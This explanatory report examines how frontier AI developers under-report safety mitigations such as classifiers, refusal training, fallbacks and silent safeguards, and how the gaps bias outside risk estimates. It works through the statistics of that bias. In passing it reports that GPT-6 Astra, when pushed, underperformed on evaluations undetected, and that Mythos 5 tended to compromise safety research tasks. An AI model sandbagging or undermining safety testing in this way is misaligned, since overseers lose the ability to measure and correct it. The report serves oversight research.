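# How under-reported safety mitigations distort outside oversight of frontier AI models

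## Frontier models, their safeguards and the people who check them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people use them through a chat app, while software developers use an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the company sets through training. Unless the company publishes the weights, outsiders can use them only as part of a system that also includes instructions, filters, account rules and monitoring. A safeguard is any measure, in the weights or in the rest of the system, that lowers the chance that the model causes harm.

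The difference between a model and a system can be large. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Two biologists who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, depending on which product they can use. Any question about how dangerous the model is has to specify which product it refers to.

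### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone uses a chat app to ask for help making a dangerous virus easier to grow. The safeguards described below are common, but developers arrange them differently, and no single product works exactly this way.

Before releasing a model, developers can remove hazardous material from its training data, a step known as data filtering. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, says filtering has limited effect because the same biology is used in vaccine research and because a model can use harmless-looking sources to piece together what was removed. Developers therefore rely more on safeguards that operate after release.

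The system first checks the account, using access controls to determine who may use the model and which of its abilities they get. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an exemption from the real-time filters for users whom staff have vetted by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

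Next, the developer's software places a block of standing instructions, the system prompt, before the user's words. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 model, safety instructions in the chat app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did over the API with no system prompt.

A classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks some requests or answers, also checks the message. OpenAI built a two-tier version for ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that browses the web and runs code on the user's behalf. A fast classifier picked out biology content and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which sorted it into permitted and forbidden kinds. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists files, search results and saved memory among the material its checks cover, so a document the user didn't write can trigger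 a block.

If the request gets past the classifier, the next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse any help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, those with both peaceful and hostile applications. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such training changes the model's behaviour but not its underlying ability. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, and a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal, can sometimes bypass it.

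OpenAI measured how well refusal training works by itself on two sets of prompts. The model answered safely 87.9% of the time when experienced attackers with relevant PhDs tried to extract forbidden material, and 96.9% of the time on borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic. Refusal training therefore failed on roughly one in eight of the attackers' prompts, and only the other layers of safeguards could keep those answers from reaching the user.

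One of those layers is the output classifier, which checks the answer before the user gets it, or while the model is still writing, and can cut it off. OpenAI's system used the same two tiers to check outputs. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI had tuned it to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would also block some harmless science.

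Some systems use fallback, which passes a blocked request to a weaker model so that the conversation can continue. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, Anthropic's system re-runs the request on Claude Opus 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Opus 5 as capable but unable to give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 could.

The last layer works after the model has answered. Anthropic runs a second set of classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, and these can be more powerful than the live ones because no user is waiting for them. OpenAI combined automated scanning of ChatGPT agent conversations with review by human experts, who could ban an account and in extreme cases notify the police.

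### What an outsider can see

Users and outside testers cannot see most of these safeguards directly. They can see a refusal, but its wording may not reveal whether it came from the model's training, the system prompt or a flag on the account. A classifier that lets a message pass leaves no visible sign, so a tester who collects a hundred harmless answers cannot tell whether the classifier was running. Offline monitoring becomes visible only if a ban follows. Data filtering looks like a gap in the model's knowledge, which is what it produces when it works.

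The developer decides whether anyone can see a block or a fallback. Anthropic's apps show the user a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Over the API, Anthropic explains, nothing switches automatically. The customer's software receives a code showing that the model stopped, and the customer must set up any fallback. A developer could also leave out the notice, and the user would then see a mediocre answer and blame the stronger model for it. A safeguard that changes or weakens answers without any sign to the user is a silent safeguard. At least one has existed at Anthropic, which expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, objected to it in June 2026, and Anthropic soon replaced it with a fallback.

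### Risk with and without safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards in place. It depends on what the model can do and on who might want to misuse it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards actually in force. The Frontier Model Forum says its members first test whether a model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

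Inherent risk is hard to measure because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could have answered. Developers therefore make a helpful-only model, a version trained or adapted not to refuse. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version for much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1 because refusals had lowered the ordinary version's scores. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused.

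Pre-mitigation evaluation tests the model without its safeguards to help assess inherent risk, while post-mitigation evaluation tests the system with them to help assess residual risk.

Many real tests are run with some safeguards on and others off. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra with the refusal training in place and the production classifiers off, and it states explicitly that the tests measure only one layer. Labels can also be inconsistent. Anthropic's September system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary but none on a later page. The later page presumably means that the blocking classifiers were off, because the model still had its refusal training. A reader who took "no safeguards" literally would overestimate how closely the model's scores reflect its ability.

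### Who reads the record

The public gets the least detail. Its main source is the system card, or model card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, which cover all its models together and discuss the safeguards in depth. The August 2026 report describes the position as of 15 July. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep fuller versions of some of these documents. OpenAI's published account of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards is a summary of an internal report, and the public copy of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report leaves out company secrets, unfinished analyses and details that could help an attacker.

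Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models, see more. Some are private or academic, and others are government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both of which OpenAI (2025) lists among its collaborators. Evaluators may receive a model, documents or both. Anthropic gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions organisations that test unreleased models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards than the public versions have. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public risk report.

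Regulators are the newest readers of developers' safety reports. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the EU code send confidential reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. A regulator may therefore have a report that no outside scientist has read, and may be unable to run the model to check it.

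### From "cannot" to "is prevented from"

Until the spring of 2025, developers mostly defended a release by arguing that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged not to need its stricter tier of protections. In May 2025, it applied that tier to its next model, Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed it. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who believed that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI explained its approach to GPT-5 in nearly the same terms.

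By 2026 much of that hedging had gone. In August Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities the person could not find anywhere else. The same month OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its scale. In September it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model the same day with strengthened protections.

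When a developer argues this way, its conclusion about risk depends on the safeguards. Anthropic openly says that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. It credits those safeguards with keeping the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low, though "still not negligible". This approach is sensible because it is hard to prove that a very capable model lacks some ability, and whether it has the ability matters less if the filters work.

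Claims about safeguards are harder for outsiders to check than claims about ability because they can go out of date in more ways. The system around a model changes after release even though the weights stay the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier in August 2026, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a time the same model could have different safeguards depending on who sold it.

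A safeguard can also be documented but switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. During that time, anyone who relied on the description of those classifiers was wrong about those conversations and had no way to find out.

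An outsider judging residual risk therefore has to know which safeguards exist, which products and users they cover, and whether they were running on the day of the test. Nearly all of this information comes from the developer. When the developer's record is incomplete, what mistakes do outsiders make, and do they overestimate or underestimate the risk?

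## What counts as under-reporting a safeguard

A developer under-reports a safeguard when a reader needs information about it to judge risk, and the report either omits the safeguard or describes it too vaguely to use. Incompleteness alone isn't under-reporting, because every record of a safeguard is incomplete. A system card with a classifier's full rules, its error rate on every kind of request and a log of every hour it ran would give most readers more detail than they want and would help attackers.

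Whether a safeguard is under-reported depends on who is reading and what they have to decide, so one paragraph in a system card could be enough for a customer and almost no help to a regulator. With the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, for example, a customer choosing a subscription needs to know that some biology questions will go to a weaker model, and roughly how often. A third-party evaluator about to publish a virology score needs to know whether the classifier was on during the test. A regulator deciding whether the release is acceptable needs to know how much the classifier misses, which products it covers and whether it has been running.

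As a rough test, a developer has under-reported a safeguard if learning the omitted fact would change a reader's conclusion. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model cannot plan a virology experiment, but would retract the claim on learning that a filter was running. In that case, the developer under-reported the filter. Leaving out the brand of chip the filter runs on would not count, because knowing it wouldn't change the evaluator's conclusion. Usually only the developer can apply this test, because the reader doesn't know what is missing.

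An omission counts as under-reporting whether or not it is deliberate. An evaluator reaches the same wrong conclusion whether a company forgets a footnote or suppresses it, though people may reasonably blame the company more for suppressing it.

### The forms it takes

The simplest form of under-reporting is omission, where the developer has a safeguard and never mentions it. Omission is hard to catch because a system card can look complete without the missing information. A reader can notice it only by comparing the card with another source, such as an older card, a help page or the product's behavior.

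A developer can also name a safeguard without describing it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company has put in place "input filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge". A reader learns only that something checks the user's messages. xAI doesn't explain what it counts as restricted, whether the filter is a list of words or a trained classifier, or whether it covers the API as well as the app. It also doesn't mention any filter on the model's answers.

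xAI gives no figure for the strength of the same filter, saying that it refuses "almost all direct requests" on these subjects. Of a thousand direct requests, a filter that catches 95% lets fifty through, and one that catches 99.9% lets one through. Plenty of people would call either rate "almost all". The claim also covers only direct requests, and anyone who wants dangerous help has good reason to ask indirectly. OpenAI gives a figure of about 84% for ChatGPT agent's slower classifier, which is less flattering than "almost all" but much more useful.

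Even a well-described safeguard can leave a test result ambiguous if the developer doesn't say whether it was on during the test. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) notes that Anthropic's launch table for its 5.1 models lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side, with a 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two models have identical weights. Based on Anthropic's footnote, paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to hacking. If Anthropic had printed a single score without saying which product earned it, readers could have overestimated or underestimated the performance of the product they were buying by five points.

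Developers also change safeguards faster than they update the documents describing them. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In early August it loosened the model's biology classifier but still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic announced the change rather than hiding it, but an evaluator relying on a copy of the card from June would have expected far more blocks than users encountered by the end of the summer.

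The obvious remedy is a dated change log, which both Anthropic and OpenAI keep. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic noted in its log that the first version had described an earlier form of its safeguards on frontier AI development. It had rewritten that passage to describe a fallback to an Opus model and deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the earlier safeguard. Readers of the current card can therefore see that an earlier safeguard existed and when the description changed. OpenAI logged six changes to its GPT-6 Astra card in the first month, mostly to correct its account of the tests or add appendices for new products.

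Dates matter more when a developer describes a safeguard by referring to another document. In August, OpenAI wrote that an update to GPT-5.6 used the same safeguards as the original GPT-5.6 card. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 had the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Such references avoid repetition, but Fable 5's biology classifier behaved very differently in June than in late August, and "the same as Fable 5" could refer to either version. Readers would naturally assume the newer one, but regulators shouldn't have to guess which version a developer means.

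Sometimes a company publishes the information where few of the people who need it will look. Anthropic lists the material its checks cover on a help page for customers, but an evaluator would probably start with the system card. OpenAI published a 91.5% refusal rate for cyber requests in a post before GPT-6 Astra's card came out. Neither company concealed anything, but a reader has to know that these pages exist.

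Redaction is more honest than silent omission because readers can see that something is missing and ask about it. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions and a section on their extent, and METR saw five of the redacted passages. Redaction still counts as under-reporting if the remaining text doesn't give readers enough information for the decision they have to make.

### Overclaiming, confidentiality and sandbagging

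Overclaiming, the opposite fault, means describing a safeguard as stronger, wider or more constantly active than it was. Anthropic had documented classifiers that it was not running on its contractors' conversations. Whatever the company intended, this came close to overclaiming because its description implied more protection than existed. Vague wording can conceal either under-reporting or overclaiming. For example, the true figure behind xAI's "almost all" could be better or worse than a reader would guess.

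A developer that sends the European Commission's AI Office a full account of its classifier, but publishes only two sentences about it, has not under-reported to the Commission. Whether it has under-reported to anyone else depends on what they need to decide. Someone deciding how worried to be may need to know only that the safeguard exists and that a competent body has checked it. An academic evaluator also needs to know whether the classifier was on during the test, and cannot learn that from a confidential filing. A developer can meet the legal minimum for disclosure and still leave an evaluator misinformed.

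A model can also underperform on a test without any safeguard being involved. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model does it strategically. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model managed to underperform on evaluations without being detected. In such a case the developer has no safeguard to report, because it has installed nothing and may not know that the model is underperforming. Refusal training is a less obvious case, since it also works through the model's own behaviour. It counts as a safeguard because the developer added it deliberately and can describe it.

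Outside testers can find it very hard to tell the effects of a safeguard from a model's own intentions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, highlights a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Fable 5, which has the same weights, launched with a silent safeguard that weakened some of its help with AI development. A tester who got poor work from Fable 5 on an AI research task in its first days could have blamed the model's intentions, the safeguard or a simple lack of skill.

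### Hard cases

The definition is harder to apply when a developer publishes several documents on the same day. Suppose a company describes a safeguard in its very long system card but omits it from the launch announcement, which is what most people read. An evaluator has no complaint, since reading the card is part of the job. But if the announcement includes benchmark scores and a customer's work will trigger the safeguard, that customer is choosing a product based on scores they won't get. The omission is under-reporting to the customer, even though the evaluator was fully informed.

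An accurate figure can still mislead the readers whom a safeguard affects most. Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5 that some requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and that this would affect under 5% of sessions. That was probably enough information for an average customer, but the figure was close to useless for a biologist because the safeguards blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

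Later launch posts raise a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cyber and biology safeguards as "strong" and explains that they are the reason the company can offer the model to everyone. That description is fine as a brief pointer, but it doesn't tell readers how many attacks get through. A launch post can reasonably leave that figure to the card.

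Fable 5's silent safeguard is an unusual case because Anthropic described it in the system card but hid it in the product. Simula still lists it among the card's governance problems, and for some readers it is one. Readers of the card knew that a small share of answers would be deliberately weaker but could not tell which ones. That was enough information for a policy analyst asking whether any developer uses such safeguards, but not for a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer or an evaluator scoring a hundred of them.

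A developer might publish a classifier's catch rate but keep secret the exact list of topics and phrases that trigger a block. By this definition, the secrecy is harmless to most readers, because an evaluator can do without the list as long as the developer says what the classifier is for, how often it fails and whether it was on. The exception is a specialist auditor who looks for requests that the rules fail to cover, and who might well need to see the list.

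### Four developers in 2025, and since

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, compared how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI described their safeguards against biological misuse. All four had recently said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. He read what each company had published and judged whether it supported the company's claims.

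He thought OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had done a reasonable job. Both had outlined a plan built around classifiers and published decent evidence that the classifiers were hard to beat, though he didn't think either had made a complete case for safety. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report contained almost nothing about them. It didn't even specify that they blocked harmful answers, let alone how well. xAI said it had deployed filters against chemical and biological weapons abuse, but didn't explain what "filters" meant or how good they were.

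xAI had also reported that the model refused almost every harmful request without the filters, answering 0% by default and 1% under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because the model would respond to direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He allowed that xAI might have built deliberately narrow safeguards that worked well within their limits. A fuller description would have settled the question, which makes this a good example of the cost of a vague one.

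The companies ranked quite differently on reporting how they protect model weights from theft, so good reporting on one safeguard evidently doesn't guarantee good reporting on another. DeepMind named the security level it had reached on a published scale, and Stein-Perlman found the claim credible but thought the level was too low. OpenAI offered nothing substantive.

The comparison is one critic's reading, without a scoring scheme that someone else could apply, but at least one of its complaints has held up. Stein-Perlman complained that some companies' safeguards looked adequate when enabled, but that outsiders couldn't tell whether they were enabled all the time. The gap in Anthropic's coverage of its contractors' conversations was this kind of problem, and Anthropic was one of the companies he had rated best.

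As of September 2026, Anthropic was still giving a fairly full account of its safeguards. It assessed Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and said which safeguards it had applied as a result. It wrote that the cybersecurity safeguards enforced the same policy as Opus 5's and were about as hard to break as Fable 5.1's. It also admitted that it was temporarily blocking more than it needed to while it worked on false positives. Readers need the earlier models' cards to understand much of this, but the account covers the safeguards' policy, strength and overblocking.

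OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, describes test conditions carefully. It states that the company ran its main benchmark of difficult prompts without system-level safeguards, meaning those outside the model's weights, and ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. In tests on self-harm and violence, the company also tried the model with a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Readers can at least tell which scores describe the model and which describe something closer to the product.

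Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads nearly all system cards, reviewed an earlier 2026 OpenAI card in *GPT 5.5*. He called it "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent cards and felt that it revealed little about what was going on. However, a longer card isn't necessarily more complete, and information can also be hidden in a very long one.

Simula provides a partial check on Google's reporting. Its researchers compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, judging the documents without testing the models. They found similar limitations at all three companies, but said Anthropic gave more information than the other two about comparisons with rival models and about contamination (test questions leaking into the training data). Neither topic is a biological safeguard, so the finding doesn't settle whether Google has fixed the omission that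 Stein-Perlman criticised.

xAI has improved its reporting in one way. In its April 2026 card, xAI explains how it trains Grok 4.20 to refuse: it first trains the model on worked examples that reason about the refusal policy, then rewards it for handling both harmless and harmful requests well. It also labels its hazard scores as "pre-mitigation", so a reader knows that the model's 54% on a test of virology troubleshooting, against 22% for human experts, is a measure of ability with the safeguards off. That is what an evaluator would want to know about a capability score.

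The filter is described in about as little detail as it was in 2025. The refusal figures are also nearly the same, with no violations on ordinary harmful requests and 1% under a user's jailbreak, or 2% when several copies of the model work together. The model complied with 30% of the openly malicious tasks in a test where it acts as an agent. xAI gave outside testers an early version to probe its refusals but doesn't report what they found.

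These four companies are far from the worst. A 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the dangerous-capability tests that eight developers had disclosed. It lists no disclosed biology or chemistry tests for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and for Meta's Llama 4 it lists only a mention of such testing, without any methods. The table covers tests, not safeguards, but a reader who knows nothing about a model's inherent risk can't learn much from a description of its filters.

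### Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro

According to the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic tested the model as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though it was also the most willing to help with harmless and dual-use security work. The quoted phrase can keep readers from mistaking these results for how the model behaves in production.

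Without that phrase, a reader would take the low refusal rate as a description of the product, when it describes the model with some of its protection missing and customers' requests meet further safeguards. In the summary, Anthropic doesn't list those safeguards or say how much they improve the rate, so someone who reads only the summary knows that the rate understates the product's refusals but not by how much. Anthropic also disclosed that it used a helpful-only version for a separate test on running a covert influence campaign.

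GPT-5.4 Pro is the opposite case. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) looked for public safety tests of Pro and found none. OpenAI had published plenty about Pro's abilities, including a score of 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on the same test.

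They had found the problem by accident. In an earlier project, Mahajan meant to run a set of laboratory biology questions on GPT-5.2 Thinking but used the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, spending $6,000. Pro did noticeably better. On reading scientific figures, it did about as well without tools as Opus 4.6 did with them. When they tried to check the result against OpenAI's own numbers, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

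After readers objected, Mahajan and the co-author added the correction that Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to be software that has the same model attempt a problem several times and then picks the best attempt. OpenAI had been releasing Pro versions without their own cards since o3-pro. One commenter suggested that OpenAI considers anything built around a model safe to release if the model itself is.

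This defence is partly fair, because a second card would add little if the safety tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking already covered people who build such software themselves. But as Mahajan and the co-author pointed out in reply, the GPT-5 card shows that OpenAI tested that model's Pro version separately on biology, because extra computation can raise scores and the model was already near a danger threshold. Readers could therefore reasonably expect OpenAI either to do the same for GPT-5.4 or to explain in a sentence why it had not.

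Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's weapons classifiers would protect it as they protect the company's other closed models. They are probably right, but they were inferring Pro's safeguards from OpenAI's usual practice, since no card for Pro existed to confirm which ones applied. OpenAI partly fixed this in its next card, for GPT-5.5, where it described Pro as the same model with more computation and said it generally treats the ordinary version's safety results as a guide to Pro's.

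### Surveys of many developers

Judging one card at a time doesn't show how common these gaps are. The best-known attempt to count them is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies.

Five of the indicators fall under "model mitigations". Four cover whether a company lists the safeguards it added after the main training, matches each to a risk, reports how well they work, and publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The fifth covers measures against theft of the weights. Three more indicators cover safeguards in the company's own products, for outside developers, and for business customers. Another covers a change log. Together they are close to a checklist for the forms of under-reporting described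 above, but no indicator specifically covers whether the safeguards were on during a test.

Companies averaged about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The drop looks worse than it probably was, because the team rewrote the indicators that year and raised the bar for several of them, according to the project's web page. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% to 30%.

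These totals are a rough guide to safeguards at best, since more than ninety of the hundred indicators concern other things, such as training data and energy use. Comparing individual indicators is more informative. Wan and colleagues found only two on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic didn't, one on rewards for finding flaws and the other on keeping users' data. So OpenAI did no better than Anthropic on any of the safeguard indicators, which agrees with Stein-Perlman's ranking from the same year.

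A larger but cruder count covers models whose weights anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for safety-related keywords in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Nearly all the models had a card, and 75.2% of them had fields specific to safety. Only 256 contained a keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

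A keyword search counts mentions, so 75.2% is best read as an upper limit on useful safety reporting. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that many of the safety sections they read were general disclaimers that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested the model or when its protections fail. They also found that a model's popularity had essentially no bearing on how thoroughly its developer documented it, so user demand doesn't seem to be pushing developers towards better model cards. The amount of detail depended much more on which company wrote the card, with Meta and Google using more of the keywords than Alibaba's Qwen team.

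*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey that year, covers the reporting of test results in general. It collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format and the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported comparable results, the outside groups had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

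None of those settings is a safeguard, and the survey can't show how often developers fail to say that a classifier was running. But disclosing the limit on an answer's length carries almost no risk for a company. If developers routinely omit even that, an evaluator who finds a score reported without its test settings has no good reason to assume that the safeguards were off.

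## How a missing safeguard biases a risk estimate

Suppose an evaluator gives a chatbot 100 hazardous tasks and it completes 20 of them. That score depends both on how many of the tasks the model could do with nothing in its way and on how often the safeguards stopped it. Call the share it could complete unguarded c, for capability, and the share that the safeguards block b. If they block tasks the model can do as often as tasks it can't, the share the evaluator sees completed, s, is:

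s = c(1 − b)

With c = 0.80 and b = 0.75, the model could do 80 of the 100 tasks, the safeguards stop it on 60 of those, and the evaluator counts 20. An evaluator who doesn't know about the safeguards assumes b is zero and reports an ability of 20%, a quarter of the true 80%. The numbers in this example and all the worked examples below are made up for illustration.

A much weaker model with no safeguards (c = 0.20, b = 0) would get the same score. So would a model with c = 0.40 and b = 0.50, or one that could do every task but had safeguards that blocked 80% of them (c = 1, b = 0.80). The evaluator observes only the score, so they can't work out both c and b from it.

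Economists call this an identification problem. Unlike sampling error, it does not shrink as the sample grows, a distinction Manski (2026) draws in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. If the evaluator ran 10,000 tasks instead of 100, they would measure the 20% very precisely but know no more about c than before.

The evaluator also cannot fill in b from experience. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's refusal rate can also change with the system prompt. When the system prompt was reworded for five models in a smaller trial, the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 7 percentage points, but those of the other three moved by between 27 and 87. An evaluator who has measured b carefully in one setup may therefore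 be badly wrong about it in another.

### How far disclosure narrows the range

A developer can help a good deal by telling the evaluator which tasks its safeguards blocked during the test. Call that share f. The evaluator knows that the model completed a share s of the tasks, and that it failed the ones it attempted freely and got wrong. Only the blocked tasks are uncertain. The model might have completed none of them or all of them, so:

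s ≤ c ≤ s + f

Manski derives the same bound for surveys in which some people don't answer. The width of the range equals the share of missing answers.

If the safeguards blocked 75 of the 100 tasks and the model completed 20, its ability is between 0.20 and 0.95. That range is nearly useless as a measurement, but an evaluator who knows this can ask for a test without the filter instead of publishing 20%. If the safeguards blocked only 5 tasks, the range is 0.20 to 0.25, and the evaluator can report a low ability with some confidence. Without disclosure, the evaluator can't distinguish these two cases. A developer whose filter barely affected a test has a selfish reason to say so, because disclosure turns a doubtful score into a usable one.

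Disclosing only that a filter was running is much less useful. The evaluator then knows that the score may be too low but not by how much, and the possible values range from 0.20 to 1.

Assuming that the blocked tasks resemble the rest gives a single estimate, but it may be too high or too low. The model completed 20 of the 25 tasks it attempted freely, so under this assumption it would have completed 80% of the others too. Statisticians call this assuming that the data are missing at random, and Manski warns that the added precision can make an estimate much less credible. The assumption is especially doubtful here because classifiers don't block tasks at random. An input classifier that blocks the most hazardous requests may also remove the hardest tasks, in which case 80% is too high. If the classifier instead screens outputs for dangerous content, it is more likely to block a correct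 answer than a failed one, which makes 80% too low. So it helps the evaluator to know what kind of classifier was running, as well as how often it blocked something.

Some benchmark builders already treat refusals as missing data. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a test of practical biology skills, drops refused attempts from the average and flags any result where the model refused at least half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of its attempts at one task and got a perfect score on the rest, so by Manski's bound its ability was between 42% and 100%.

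### The opposite error

Suppose an evaluator tests a helpful-only version of a model, finds that it completes 80% of the tasks, and is not told about the product's safeguards. The 80% figure is a fine measure of inherent risk, but it may be far too high as a forecast of what a malicious customer could get the product to do.

Let the product's safeguards block 99% of hazardous requests, and let an attacker who meets a block get past it 5% of the time. The attacker can succeed because the safeguards miss the request or because the attacker defeats them:

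0.80 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.048

The residual success rate is about 4.8%, so the evaluator who relied on the unguarded test has overestimated it about seventeen times over.

Most of that 4.8% comes from attackers who defeat a block. Improving the block rate from 99% to 99.9% would lower the result only to about 4.1%, while halving the rate at which attackers get past a block, to 2.5%, would lower it to 2.8%. A developer that publishes only its block rate on direct requests, as xAI did with the phrase "almost all", therefore leaves out the more important number, which is how often attackers get past a block. An evaluator who tests the guarded product only with direct requests would also miss those attackers and report 0.8%, about a sixth of the true figure.

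The 5% is also the chance on a single try. If tries were independent, an attacker with twenty tries would have a 64% chance of getting past the block at least once. If the developer banned the account after three tries, the chance would fall to 14%. Real tries aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures, and a banned attacker may be able to open another account. Still, a ban policy can reduce risk more than a better classifier, and a test that sends each prompt once can't measure that effect.

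### Safeguards that fail together

An evaluator may not be able to tell how well several safeguards work together from a separate description of each. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of dangerous requests, and either can block a request by itself. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 0.01% of dangerous requests. If they miss exactly the same requests, the pair still misses 1%. An evaluator who knows only these miss rates can therefore misestimate the residual risk by a factor of a hundred, even when the developer has reported both rates accurately.

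Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

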